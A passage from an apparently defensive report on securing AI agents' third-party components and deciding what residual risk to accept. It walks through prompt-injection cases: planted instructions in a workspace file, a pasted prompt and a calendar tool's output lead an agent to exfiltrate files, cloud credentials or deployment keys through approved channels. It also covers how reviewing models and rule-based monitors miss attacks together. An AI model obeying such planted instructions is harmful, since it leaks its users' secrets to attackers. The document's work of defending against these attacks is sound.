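A stolen file is of little use to an attacker who can't get it off the machine, so it helps to have an allow-list, which permits connections only to named destinations. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks each hostname against the list. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) allows expected destinations, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

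Attackers can still steal data through an allowed domain. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's API to work, so api.anthropic.com was on its allow-list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could include instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

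Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants every function the domain offers. It fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. Broad destinations such as github.com are a poor choice for an allow-list because anyone can open an account there and receive data. An allow-list is therefore safest when it restricts accounts and operations as well as addresses. Sandlock can restrict the method and path of web requests, but for encrypted traffic the confined program must accept a certificate that lets Sandlock read its messages.

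### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A component can't leak a credential it never had. In a test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but asked Claude to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little evidence that it was malicious. Hiding the file or blocking the connection would have prevented the theft whatever the model did.

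By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials, so users have to list the credentials they want to protect. OpenAI's Codex lets users mark files as unreadable in a permission profile. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while a setup script installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work.

A proxy can hold a credential that a component needs. Claude Code, for example, can give a sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder and swap in the real key only when a request goes to an approved host. The component then can't copy the key, but it can still use it through the proxy for as long as it runs. A narrow key limits what the component can do, so a key that can read one calendar is safer than one that opens the whole account. Giving the key a short lifetime limits later use.

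### Making files read-only

Read-only access prevents a component from damaging files or leaving something behind for a later session. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the agent's settings, skills and hooks, and Codex protects its own configuration folder and the project's Git data. A worm confined this way would have trouble planting settings files like those that came with the Tensorlake package. An MCP server that runs outside Claude Code's sandbox is not subject to these restrictions.

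Some tools restrict changes to files without blocking them entirely. Cowork can let the agent change files in a folder but not delete them. Sandlock can divert all of a program's changes to a separate copy, so the user can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. Neither measure keeps a file secret, because a component that can read a file may be able to send it elsewhere.

### Asking a person first

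Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. This doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but prompts that people almost always approve are weak protection against a rare attack.

Users give each permission prompt more attention when they see fewer of them. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little harm inside it. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This approach works only if they notice when something is going wrong.

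A second model can review requests in place of the user. OpenAI uses one for Codex actions that cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic's version catches about 83% of actions in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. That figure doesn't measure how well the model catches deliberate attacks by a component.

Human approval is most useful for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as making a payment, publishing software or sending a message to a new recipient. The user should list these actions. Codex always requires approval for MCP calls labeled "destructive", but the server's author writes the label, and a malicious author can leave it out.

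The approval prompt must also show what will happen. Someone who approved an email through postmark-mcp would have seen the intended recipient but not the blind copy, which the server added afterwards. Only a check between the server and Postmark could have shown the final message.

### When the agent does the damage itself

Suppose the calendar server runs in a virtual machine, has no access to the developer's files and can connect only to the calendar service. The developer asks the agent what is on Thursday's calendar. The server returns the events along with an instruction to read the deployment keys, put them in the description of a new event and invite a certain guest. If the agent follows the instruction, it reads the keys with its own file tool and creates the event through the server's ordinary function. The calendar service then emails the invitation, including the keys, to the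 attacker.

The virtual machine worked as designed. The server never accessed the keys, and the agent had permission for everything it did. Process isolation limits what a program can do directly, but it can't distinguish agent actions that serve the user from those that serve someone who wrote part of the model's input. A malicious skill is even harder to isolate because its instructions don't run in a separate process.

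Wang and Zheng, drawing on earlier work, argue that this kind of theft becomes possible when one agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. They propose dividing a task into stages with different permissions. One stage could read calendar entries without access to secrets or the network, and pass only dates and times to the next. The developer has to divide the task well, and a compromised stage can still pass on false information. A subagent in Claude Code doesn't create such a division, because it runs in the same process and with the same sandbox settings as the main agent.

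Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, set out four conditions that an agent would have to meet for its actions to reflect what the user wanted:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from the authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: sensitive data goes only to authorised destinations.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant text can't sway the agent's decisions. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the agent's decision on a request *q* after reading data *d*, then adding irrelevant text *δ* must leave it unchanged: *J*(*q*, *d* + *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*).
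- Tool integrity: each component does only what its declared interface and documentation describe, with no hidden side effects.

Qu and colleagues rated eleven defences against these four conditions and found that none fully met them all. Six were designed for agents in general and provide no tool integrity because they assume that tools are honest. One of these, CaMeL, fully meets the conditions on instructions and data flow because it plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. The other five were designed for OpenClaw and provide partial tool integrity. They include NemoClaw, which uses operating-system rules, and IronClaw, which runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly. The ratings are based on each system's design rather than on attacks against it, so they identify missing protections but don't measure how often existing ones fail.

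### Holding a component to what it declares

Installing a skill usually lets it take any action available to the agent, although the user approved only the declared actions. Tool integrity requires a system that refuses any undeclared action.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) turns this into a rule that software can check. A capability is a pair (*r*, *ℓ*), where *r* is a type of resource, such as files or the network, and *ℓ* is a level of access (none, read, write or admin, in increasing order). A component may take an action that needs (*r*, *ℓ*) only if it has declared access to *r* at level *ℓ* or higher. A component that calls another can pass on only capabilities it already has. If the calendar tool declares only write access to the network, the system won't let it read an SSH key, because that needs (files, read).

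His tool, SkillFortify, applies the rule before installation. It works out which capabilities a skill's code and configuration appear to need and compares them with the ones the skill declares. On a benchmark of 540 skills, it flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones (93%) and none of the 270 benign ones. It caught every reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. It missed all eight skills that exploited confusion between package names, because detecting those requires information from a registry.

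The results are weaker evidence than they look. Bhardwaj generated the benchmark with a program, and its benign skills contain nothing that resembles an attack. Real skills often run commands and connect to the internet for good reasons, and he acknowledges they would be a harder test. Pattern matching alone accounted for all 250 detections, so his more sophisticated analysis, which traces data from secrets to outside addresses, added none.

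The formal part adds a guarantee rather than more detections. If SkillFortify finds no violation, none of the operations it extracted from the skill exceeds the declaration. The guarantee doesn't cover commands the code assembles while running or anything the model does because of the skill's prose. Bhardwaj also describes a sandbox that would check every action at run time, but it is only a design so far.

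Declarations have to be specific to be useful. Under Bhardwaj's scheme, write access to the network covers every address, so postmark-mcp could have declared this access accurately and still copied the emails. MCP servers describe their tools' inputs and outputs but don't have to declare which permissions they need. Users therefore have to write the declaration themselves, naming the exact addresses, files, credentials and functions that the component may use, and enforce it with the controls described above. Wang and Zheng suggest that an MCP server could run each tool call as a separate process with its own limits, so that a tool for reading events would have tighter limits than one for deleting them.

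A component can still do harm while staying within its declared permissions. A calendar tool that is allowed to delete events can delete the wrong ones, and Qu and colleagues conclude that neither code analysis nor sandboxing can fully prevent this.

### One MCP server, before and after

The table uses the example of the calendar server on the developer's workstation, where a publishing token put the application in tier 3. The developer runs the server locally with Claude Code's default settings. Each row adds a control to those above it. The losses are invented.

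| Control added | What the server can reach | Worst credible harm | Loss | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All the developer's files, keys and tokens; any internet address; the agent | A malicious release of the developer's packages | $5 million | 3 |
| Install scripts blocked | The same, once the server starts | The same | $5 million | 3 |
| Small virtual machine containing only the server's own read-only files and its calendar key | The calendar account; any internet address; the agent | The same, if the agent obeys a planted instruction | $5 million | 3 |
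| Allow-list containing only the calendar service | The calendar account; the agent | The same, if the agent obeys | $5 million | 3 |
| A separate agent for calendar work, under an account with no code, keys or tokens and no other tools | The calendar account; an agent that can do nothing else | Stolen appointments, deleted events, false invitations | $20,000 | 2 |
| A proxy that holds a short-lived key to one calendar and rejects other keys | One calendar, while the server runs | The same, for that calendar only | $8,000 | 2 |
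| Human approval for invitations and deletions | The same calendar, but it can't invite guests or delete events unaided | A false answer about the schedule, or a harmful invitation approved by mistake | $3,000 | 2 |

The virtual machine and the allow-list make the worst loss less likely but don't reduce its size, because a malicious server can still try to get the agent to use the publishing token. They prevent the server from stealing the token directly, so the attacker needs the agent to follow a planted instruction, which the agent may refuse to do.

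The large fall in possible loss comes from separating the agents, but the reduction attributed to each control depends on the order of the rows. If the developer had started with the separate account, it would have removed most of the possible loss, because the server and the agent would both have run under it. The virtual machine would then mainly protect against kernel flaws and mistakes in the account's permissions. A developer with only an hour to spend should start with the separate account.

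Together, the controls lower the worst loss by more than 99.9%, because one token accounted for nearly all of it. On a machine where the component needs the most valuable data to work, as in the hospital's scheduling system, the same controls would reduce the worst loss much less.

The application could easily return to tier 3. If the developer later connects the calendar agent to a work email account, the server might be able to reach everything in that mailbox, including password-reset messages for other systems, and the developer has to rate the application again.

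## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The controls on the calendar server reduced its worst loss to $3,000. To decide whether that is low enough, the organisation needs a rule, preferably one it chose before anybody wanted a particular component. Economists and safety regulators have proposed several rules, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same component.

### One component in three places

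Suppose a household, an online shop and a manufacturer are considering the same component. For each of them, it has a 0.1% chance a year of causing the full loss, and a $5,000 review would remove 80% of that risk. These figures are invented, though 0.1% is at the low end of the base rates for malicious skills.

| | Household's home assistant (tier 2) | Shop's customer-support agent (tier 3) | Manufacturer's payment agent (tier 4) |
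|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | $2,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss a year | $2 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss a year after a review | $0.40 | $40 | $4,000 |
| Loss that a review prevents in a year | $1.60 | $160 | $16,000 |

### Minimising expected cost

The simplest rule is to choose whatever gives the lowest total of spending and expected loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, wrote the net benefit of spending *z* dollars on security as:

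(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

Here *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that it succeeds with it. *L* is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful attack would do.

For the manufacturer, the review prevents $16,000 of expected loss in the first year and costs $5,000, a net gain of $11,000. For the shop, the same review is a net loss of $4,840. The review saves more than it costs in the first year if the full loss is above $6.25 million, the point at which 0.1% × 80% × the full loss equals $5,000.

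The comparison should also include doing without the component. Running it unreviewed costs the manufacturer $20,000 a year in expected losses. Reviewing it first costs $9,000 in the first year ($5,000 for the review and $4,000 in remaining expected losses). The manufacturer should refuse the component if its value to the company is less than $9,000 a year. The household should install the component if it is worth more than $2 to them.

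### Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar of security spending prevents less expected loss than the one before, so a firm should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of curves with this property, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

In an example based on one of their curves, a firm expects to lose $400,000, and its first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach. At that point, one more dollar would prevent only one more dollar of loss, so the firm should stop, having spent 25% of the original expected loss. It still expects to lose $200,000, but preventing more of that would cost more than it saves.

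In the example, the ceiling allows the household to spend $0.74, the shop $74 and the manufacturer about $7,400. These answers agree with the expected-cost rule, but the two rules conflict for any full loss between $6.25 million and about $13.6 million. If the full loss were $10 million, for example, the ceiling would be about $3,700, which rules out a $5,000 review that prevents $8,000 of loss.

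The two rules conflict because Gordon and Loeb's proof explicitly assumes that a firm can adjust its spending in small steps, without fixed costs. Reviews don't fit this assumption, since a firm can't expect three quarters of a review to provide three quarters of the benefit. When the rules disagree about a single indivisible safeguard, the expected-cost calculation is the one to follow.

The 37% ceiling doesn't always hold, even for adjustable spending. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but makes it worth spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure close to 100%. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the ceiling also assumes the firm finds the best safeguards available at each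 price.

Another of Gordon and Loeb's results is more useful for choosing between safeguards. On some curves, the best amount to spend falls to zero when a system is extremely vulnerable, because any protection strong enough to help much costs too much. For example, if a skill downloads new instructions every hour, a $5,000 review is out of date within an hour. The money would be better spent limiting what the skill can reach.

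Both economic rules assume a risk-neutral firm, one that is indifferent between losing $20,000 every year and having a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $20 million. A manufacturer that would go bankrupt if it lost $20 million would prefer the smaller, certain loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason, so their calculation doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a tier 4 application.

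### A limit on the chance of severe harm

Safety regulators start from the harm instead of the budget. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions by the annual chance of death. HSE regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, people may run a risk for its benefits if they have reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

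That last phrase has a legal meaning. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about securing the roof and sides of a mine road, the Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE takes this as a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk, and a company can't use being unable to afford the measure as an excuse. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for sites with dangerous chemicals, mentions a suggested ceiling of 10 on the ratio of cost to benefit.

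HSE describes its numbers as guidelines and warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. They are outer limits that most industries stay well within. In British construction, for example, the yearly death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000. HSE still relies on the framework but doesn't offer it to companies as guidance on what they must do.

The limits concern one person's risk of death from an activity, so applying them to financial losses is only an analogy. Suppose the manufacturer accepts at most a 0.01% chance of a severe loss each year. Before a review, the component carries a 0.1% chance, ten times the limit. The review lowers this to 0.02%, still twice the limit. The manufacturer could now install the component under the expected-cost rule, but to meet the limit it must add another safeguard or reject the component.

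The gap widens with more components. If the payment agent uses 20 like this one, and they turn harmful independently, the chance that at least one causes the loss is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2% a year, which is about 200 times the limit. Reviewing all 20 would cost $100,000 and still leave the chance at 40 times the limit. If a single cause, such as one author's stolen password, would turn all 20 harmful together, the chance could be as low as 0.1%, which is still ten times the limit.

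A limit on each component would hide this problem. HSE expects companies to consider hazards together rather than in isolation, so the limit should cover the whole application. AI developers have little practice to draw on, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how they should combine evaluations of separate risks into one decision.

If the manufacturer divides its limit equally among 20 components, each can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of causing the $20 million loss. No realistic amount of checking can show that a component's risk is that low. The manufacturer can meet its limit more convincingly by using fewer components or by making the loss impossible, for instance with a payment cap that its bank enforces.

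The shop's $200,000 loss isn't severe by this definition, so the shop only has to do what is reasonably practicable. A $5,000 review that prevents $160 a year in losses costs 31 times its first-year benefit, which is too much even if a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 is acceptable. But if the shop runs 20 such components, their combined expected loss is about $4,000 a year. A $5,000 sandbox that cut this loss by 80% would save $3,200 a year and pay for itself in about 19 months. Safeguards that cover every component are often better value than reviewing components one at a time.

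### No unreviewed component above a given tier

An organisation can also forbid unreviewed components above a certain tier, without estimating any probabilities. Software can enforce this rule even when an agent tries to install something at night, and employees in a hurry have no estimate to dispute.

HSE has a narrow precedent for a ban. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control that nobody could trust the safeguards. HSE says such bans are rare because technology can now control most risks. Many components are easier to contain than a carcinogenic vapour, which weakens the case for a ban in tier 3. The case is stronger in tier 4, where the agent often needs dangerous permissions to do its work.

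If the line is above tier 2, the shop has to spend $5,000 to prevent $160 a year in losses, or do without the component. The manufacturer can install its component after a review, even though the remaining chance is twice its probability limit. A ban also sets no limit on the number of reviewed components, and it gives employees a reason to count a two-minute look as a review.

| Rule | Household | Shop | Manufacturer |
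|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Install unreviewed | Install unreviewed | Review, then install |
| Spend at most 37% of expected loss | No review | No review | Review is within the ceiling |
| Severe loss at most once in 10,000 years | Loss isn't severe | Loss isn't severe; add safeguards that are reasonably practicable | Review isn't enough |
| No unreviewed component above tier 2 | Install unreviewed | Review or refuse | Review or refuse |

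### Which inputs change the decision

The next table changes one input at a time. The last two columns refer to the manufacturer.

| Change | Full loss above which a review pays within a year | Cheaper choice | Chance after a review, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.25 million | Review | 2 times |
| Yearly chance of 0.01% instead of 0.1% | $62.5 million | No review | 0.2 times |
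| Yearly chance of 1% | $625,000 | Review | 20 times |
| Review removes 40% of the risk instead of 80% | $12.5 million | Review | 6 times |
| Review removes 95% | $5.3 million | Review | 0.5 times |
| Review costs $20,000, or $5,000 for a new version every three months | $25 million | No review | 2 times |

The cost of a review affects only the expected-cost decision. Whether the component meets the limit depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how much of that risk the review removes. Frequent updates can make an otherwise worthwhile review cost more than it saves, which is another reason to pin versions and read only the changes between them.

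The 80% figure is the least trustworthy, particularly if it comes from a test of an automated scanner. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%). In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different configuration of Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills from sources set aside for testing. SkillFortify caught 93% on its author's own benchmark but 25.3% in *MaliciousSkillBench*, where it also wrongly flagged half of the harmless skills. If the manufacturer relied on a scan that caught 2.5%, the yearly chance would fall only from 0.1% to 0.0975%.

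### When safeguards fail together

Organisations usually use several safeguards and calculate their combined effect by multiplication. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if *n* safeguards fail independently and each safeguard *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, the attack gets past all of them with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a sandbox that, like the review, stops 80% of attacks. Whether this brings the risk within the limit depends on how many of the attacks missed by the review are also missed by the sandbox. If the misses are independent, 4% of attacks (20% of 20%) get through both, and the yearly chance falls to 0.004%, well within the limit. If the sandbox misses exactly the same attacks as the review, 20% still get through and the chance stays at 0.02%, twice the limit.

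Some overlap is likely. A reviewer may mistake a harmful instruction in a skill for good practice. The agent then follows it using tools and connections that the sandbox permits, so the same instruction gets past both safeguards. If 10% of attacks get past both for a shared reason like this, and the remaining misses are independent, about 11% get through in total. The yearly chance is then 0.011%, just over the limit.

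A third safeguard doesn't help unless it can stop some of that shared 10%. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered guardrails for generative AI, proves more generally that extra layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of failures that have a common cause. Only reducing the common cause can guarantee a lower rate.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agents' actions miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Used together, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But two language models that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% when used together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

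Yang also calculated from these results that a pair of models was equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.6 independent safeguards, while a model combined with the rules was equivalent to roughly two. Improving one safeguard doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three models had let through.

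The checks would probably perform worse than these figures suggest against an attack on a valuable target, because nobody in the test was trying to evade them. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from an area they weren't written for, and an attacker who can read the rules can get an even larger share past them.

Multiplying the miss rates of ClawHub's three scanners is valid only if they miss malicious skills independently. The scanners' low agreement doesn't show that they do, because most of their flags are on skills that nobody has shown to be malicious.

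A cautious planner groups safeguards by what could defeat them and counts only the best one in each group. Two scanners that read the same text count as one, and so do two controls that the same administrator password can switch off. It is more reasonable to multiply the failure probabilities of a human review, a network boundary and a bank's payment cap, although the product is still an optimistic estimate of the chance that all three fail.

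### If the probabilities are guesses

All of these methods except the ban depend on attack probabilities that nobody knows well. Gordon and Loeb concede there is no simple procedure for finding them. HSE warns that past incidents can mislead if the sample is small, the period is short or the technology has changed, and all three apply to agent components.

A rough guess at the probability is still enough when any plausible value would lead to the same decision. No probability of harm could justify the household's review, because even certain harm would cost only $2,000. For the shop, the review is worth paying for only if the component's yearly chance of causing the loss is above 3.1%. Ordinary base rates are well below that, but the 11.9% rate Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign was above it. The shop can install without a $5,000 review in normal times and stop installing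 when it hears of a campaign.

The manufacturer's break-even chance is 0.03%, about a third of the assumed 0.1%, so an ordinary error in the estimate could reverse the decision. The manufacturer would do better to choose a safeguard that works whatever the probability is. A payment cap that the bank enforces limits the loss equally well whether the chance of an attack is 0.01% or 10%.

Attackers also respond to what they might gain. The example gives the component the same chance of causing harm in all three places, but a thief has more reason to prepare an attack on a payment agent than on a household calendar. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added a rational attacker to this kind of model and found that Gordon and Loeb's version often recommends spending too little. Estimates of the chance of harm in high tiers should therefore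 be well above the registry average.

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

A company that minimises its own expected cost will ignore losses that fall on others. With a worm such as ChainDrop, which spreads through its victims' own packages, those losses can be most of the total.

Suppose the shop also publishes software, and its agent can reach the publishing token. The shop's own loss is still $200,000, but a worm would also cost 1,000 other businesses $10,000 each. The full loss is now $10.2 million, and the expected loss is $10,200 a year. The $5,000 review would prevent $8,160 of that, so it is worth doing, although the shop itself would save only $160.

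Gordon and Loeb later worked with other researchers to extend their model to this kind of harm. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports their finding that a firm's socially best spending rises by at most 37% of the expected loss to others. For the shop, that raises the ceiling from $74 to about $3,750. The ceiling would still rule out the $5,000 review because, as before, nobody can buy a review in small steps.

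Counting everyone's losses doesn't make the shop pay for them, and it doesn't settle whether the shop may expose other people to them. HSE sets a limit for the public that is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and describes the public's risk as one that others have imposed. It makes sense to treat components the same way. A developer may accept a high chance of losing their own files, but should apply a stricter limit to a token that someone could use to infect other people's machines. Removing the token from the agent's reach usually costs much less than reviewing the component.

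### What refusing costs

Refusing a component avoids the risk of using it, but the task usually still needs doing. HSE notes that banning one solvent may lead people to use a more dangerous one. Someone who can't install a component may write a replacement, or ask an agent to write one, and that code can have flaws too.

If the manufacturer's home-made replacement has a 0.05% chance a year of causing the $20 million loss through a flaw, it is safer than the unreviewed component (0.1%) but riskier than the reviewed one (0.02%). The 0.05% is invented, and the real figure depends on the task. A twenty-line calendar script is easy to write and check, and writing it in-house removes the risk of a malicious author. Home-made encryption is much more dangerous than a widely used library, because mistakes in it are hard to see and few outsiders will look for them.

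Having several AI models write or check the code helps less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. These results don't give a rate of security flaws in home-made code.

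A strict rule also refuses many harmless components if it relies on scanners. In the test where Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills, it also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. A company that refused everything flagged would lose more than half of the harmless skills, and some employees would run them on personal machines instead, where the company has no safeguards. The company should normally have someone review a flagged component, and refuse it by default only in tier 4.

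### A proposal for each tier

None of the rules works well alone. HSE reached a similar conclusion about safety regulation. In its view, weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, fixed limits can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and demanding the best available technology everywhere ignores cost. Its framework combines all three approaches. For agents, *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) suggests a compatible order, in which risk estimates may rank the permitted actions but never relax a hard limit.

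The proposal below therefore begins with minimum safeguards that apply whatever the estimated risk. The organisation then checks the combined remaining risk of all the application's components against the limit. Once that risk is within the limit, the organisation keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost too much for the harm it would prevent. Finally, it compares the risk that still remains with the components' value.

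This is a reasoned proposal, not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports the idea that organisations can accept more failures where the harm is minor and need stronger controls where it is serious, but it deliberately prescribes no specific controls. The 1 in 10,000 limit and the cost ratio of 10 come from HSE by analogy. The tier 3 figures are less strict versions of these, and an organisation with more to lose should tighten them. Where people could die, HSE's limits on individual risk should also apply.

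Each tier includes the safeguards of the tiers below it, and a stricter safeguard replaces a looser one.

| Tier | Minimum safeguards | Unreviewed components | Limit for all components together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disposable | Install from the confirmed source; keep real data and working logins off the machine | Allowed | None, provided that the application stays in tier 1 |
| 2. Personal | Automated scan and a reading of the setup steps; exact versions, a lockfile and a cooldown; a separate account or sandbox without unrelated credentials | Allowed | The owner could afford the worst loss, and the expected loss is less than the components are worth |
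| 3. Shared | Human review of each version, to a depth that the stakes justify; automatic provenance checks; allowed destinations only; narrow, short-lived keys; human approval for actions that nobody can undo | Only where isolation limits the worst harm to tier 2 | A serious loss at most once in 1,000 years, then further safeguards that cost up to 3 times what they prevent |
| 4. Critical | Full review and test of each version; installation only from an internal store; an independent rebuild where possible; a control outside the agent against the worst harm | Not allowed | A severe loss at most once in 10,000 years, then further safeguards that cost up to 10 times what they prevent |

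Under this proposal, the household installs the component after a scan and a few minutes' reading. The shop doesn't need a $5,000 review. It can isolate the component well enough to bring the worst harm down to tier 2, or pay for a short review, which is justified on cost alone if it prevents more in losses than it costs. The manufacturer can't install the component after a review alone, because the remaining chance of harm is twice the limit. If its bank caps the agent's payments at $50,000 a day and someone checks the payments every evening, the $20 million loss is no longer credible. The application then falls to tier 3, and the manufacturer can decide again with $50,000 as the loss.

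## Who may accept the risk, and what must follow

At the manufacturer, one employee wants the payment component, another reviews it, and a director is responsible for the company's money. If nobody has decided which of them can accept the remaining risk, each may later believe that one of the others accepted it.

### Separating the request from the decision

The person who asks for a component benefits at once, while most of the possible loss falls on other people. For example, a developer who saves an hour a week with a new tool would not personally repay customers whose data it leaked.

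US federal agencies separate assessing a risk from accepting it under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published in December 2018. A system owner assembles the evidence and an assessor tests the safeguards. Only a senior "authorizing official" can then decide to accept the risk. A deputy can do all of the official's preparatory work but can't make or sign the decision.

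Authorizing officials have a stake in the system working, because they usually control its budget or run the operation that depends on it. Unlike the developer, they are also accountable for any loss. The assessor provides a more independent view, and the official decides how independent the assessor has to be.

The framework covers whole systems and binds only federal agencies. The table adapts it to components. The roles and time limits are proposals.

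| Tier | Who may accept the risk | Longest acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disposable | Whoever uses the machine | Until someone adds real data or a working login |
| 2. Personal | The person who would bear the loss; in a company, a manager who did not ask for the component | 12 months |
| 3. Shared | The manager who answers for the data or systems at risk | 6 months |
| 4. Critical | The executive who answers for the service or the money | 3 months |

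A sole trader has to fill every role. The best substitute for a second person is probably to write down the largest tolerable loss before looking for a tool.

One team's acceptance of a risk doesn't cover another team. When a federal agency wants to use a system that another agency has authorised, NIST lets it reuse the evidence, but an official from the agency that wants to use the system must accept the risk. That official considers how old the evidence is, whether the system will run in a different environment and how sensitive the new data is. A calendar server that one team accepted on an isolated laptop therefore needs a new decision before another team runs it alongside customer records.

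NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022) says that contracts normally settle who is responsible for what in a supply chain. It also warns that a buyer's visibility and control shrink with each further supplier. A free component usually comes with no contract beyond its licence, and its author does not know that it will run next to a publishing token, so only the installing organisation can judge whether the component is fit for that setting.

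### What governments advise about agents' tools

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The full text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure. They also recommend a trusted registry of third-party components, readable logs of every tool an agent uses, and automatic cuts to an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Organisations should record who owns the risk, and use only components whose risks the owner fully understands and accepts. Few owners could meet this standard for a package with 60 dependencies, which is a good reason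 to use fewer packages.

In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company connects a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions. This lets the attacker reach account functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The company should have checked permissions at every request instead of only once.

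The agencies recommend keeping components up to date, which conflicts with a cooldown unless "up to date" means the newest version whose cooldown has ended. They also suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. This suggestion calls for caution because, in Yang's measurements, pairs of language models missed many of the same harmful actions.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than the four-tier proposal. Read literally, this advice rules out the hospital's scheduling agent and the manufacturer's payment agent, however good the safeguards. The advice isn't binding, but an executive who accepts a tier 4 risk should record why the organisation is not following it.

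The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points in July, including human approval for high-impact actions and the validation of third-party tools. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it may help people describe a risk in an acceptance record, but it doesn't provide a scale for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

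### What EU law requires

Under Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must reduce the risks until they can judge the residual risk acceptable. They must make this judgment both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for it.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it can't eliminate and give the system's users the information they need. This standard seems to give cost less weight than the expected-cost rule does. The risks are to health, safety and fundamental rights, so calculating the company's own losses isn't enough to decide whether they are acceptable.

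The provider keeps this duty when it uses a free component. Article 25 requires suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs. It exempts suppliers who publish under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. When a supplier is exempt, the provider has to find the evidence itself.

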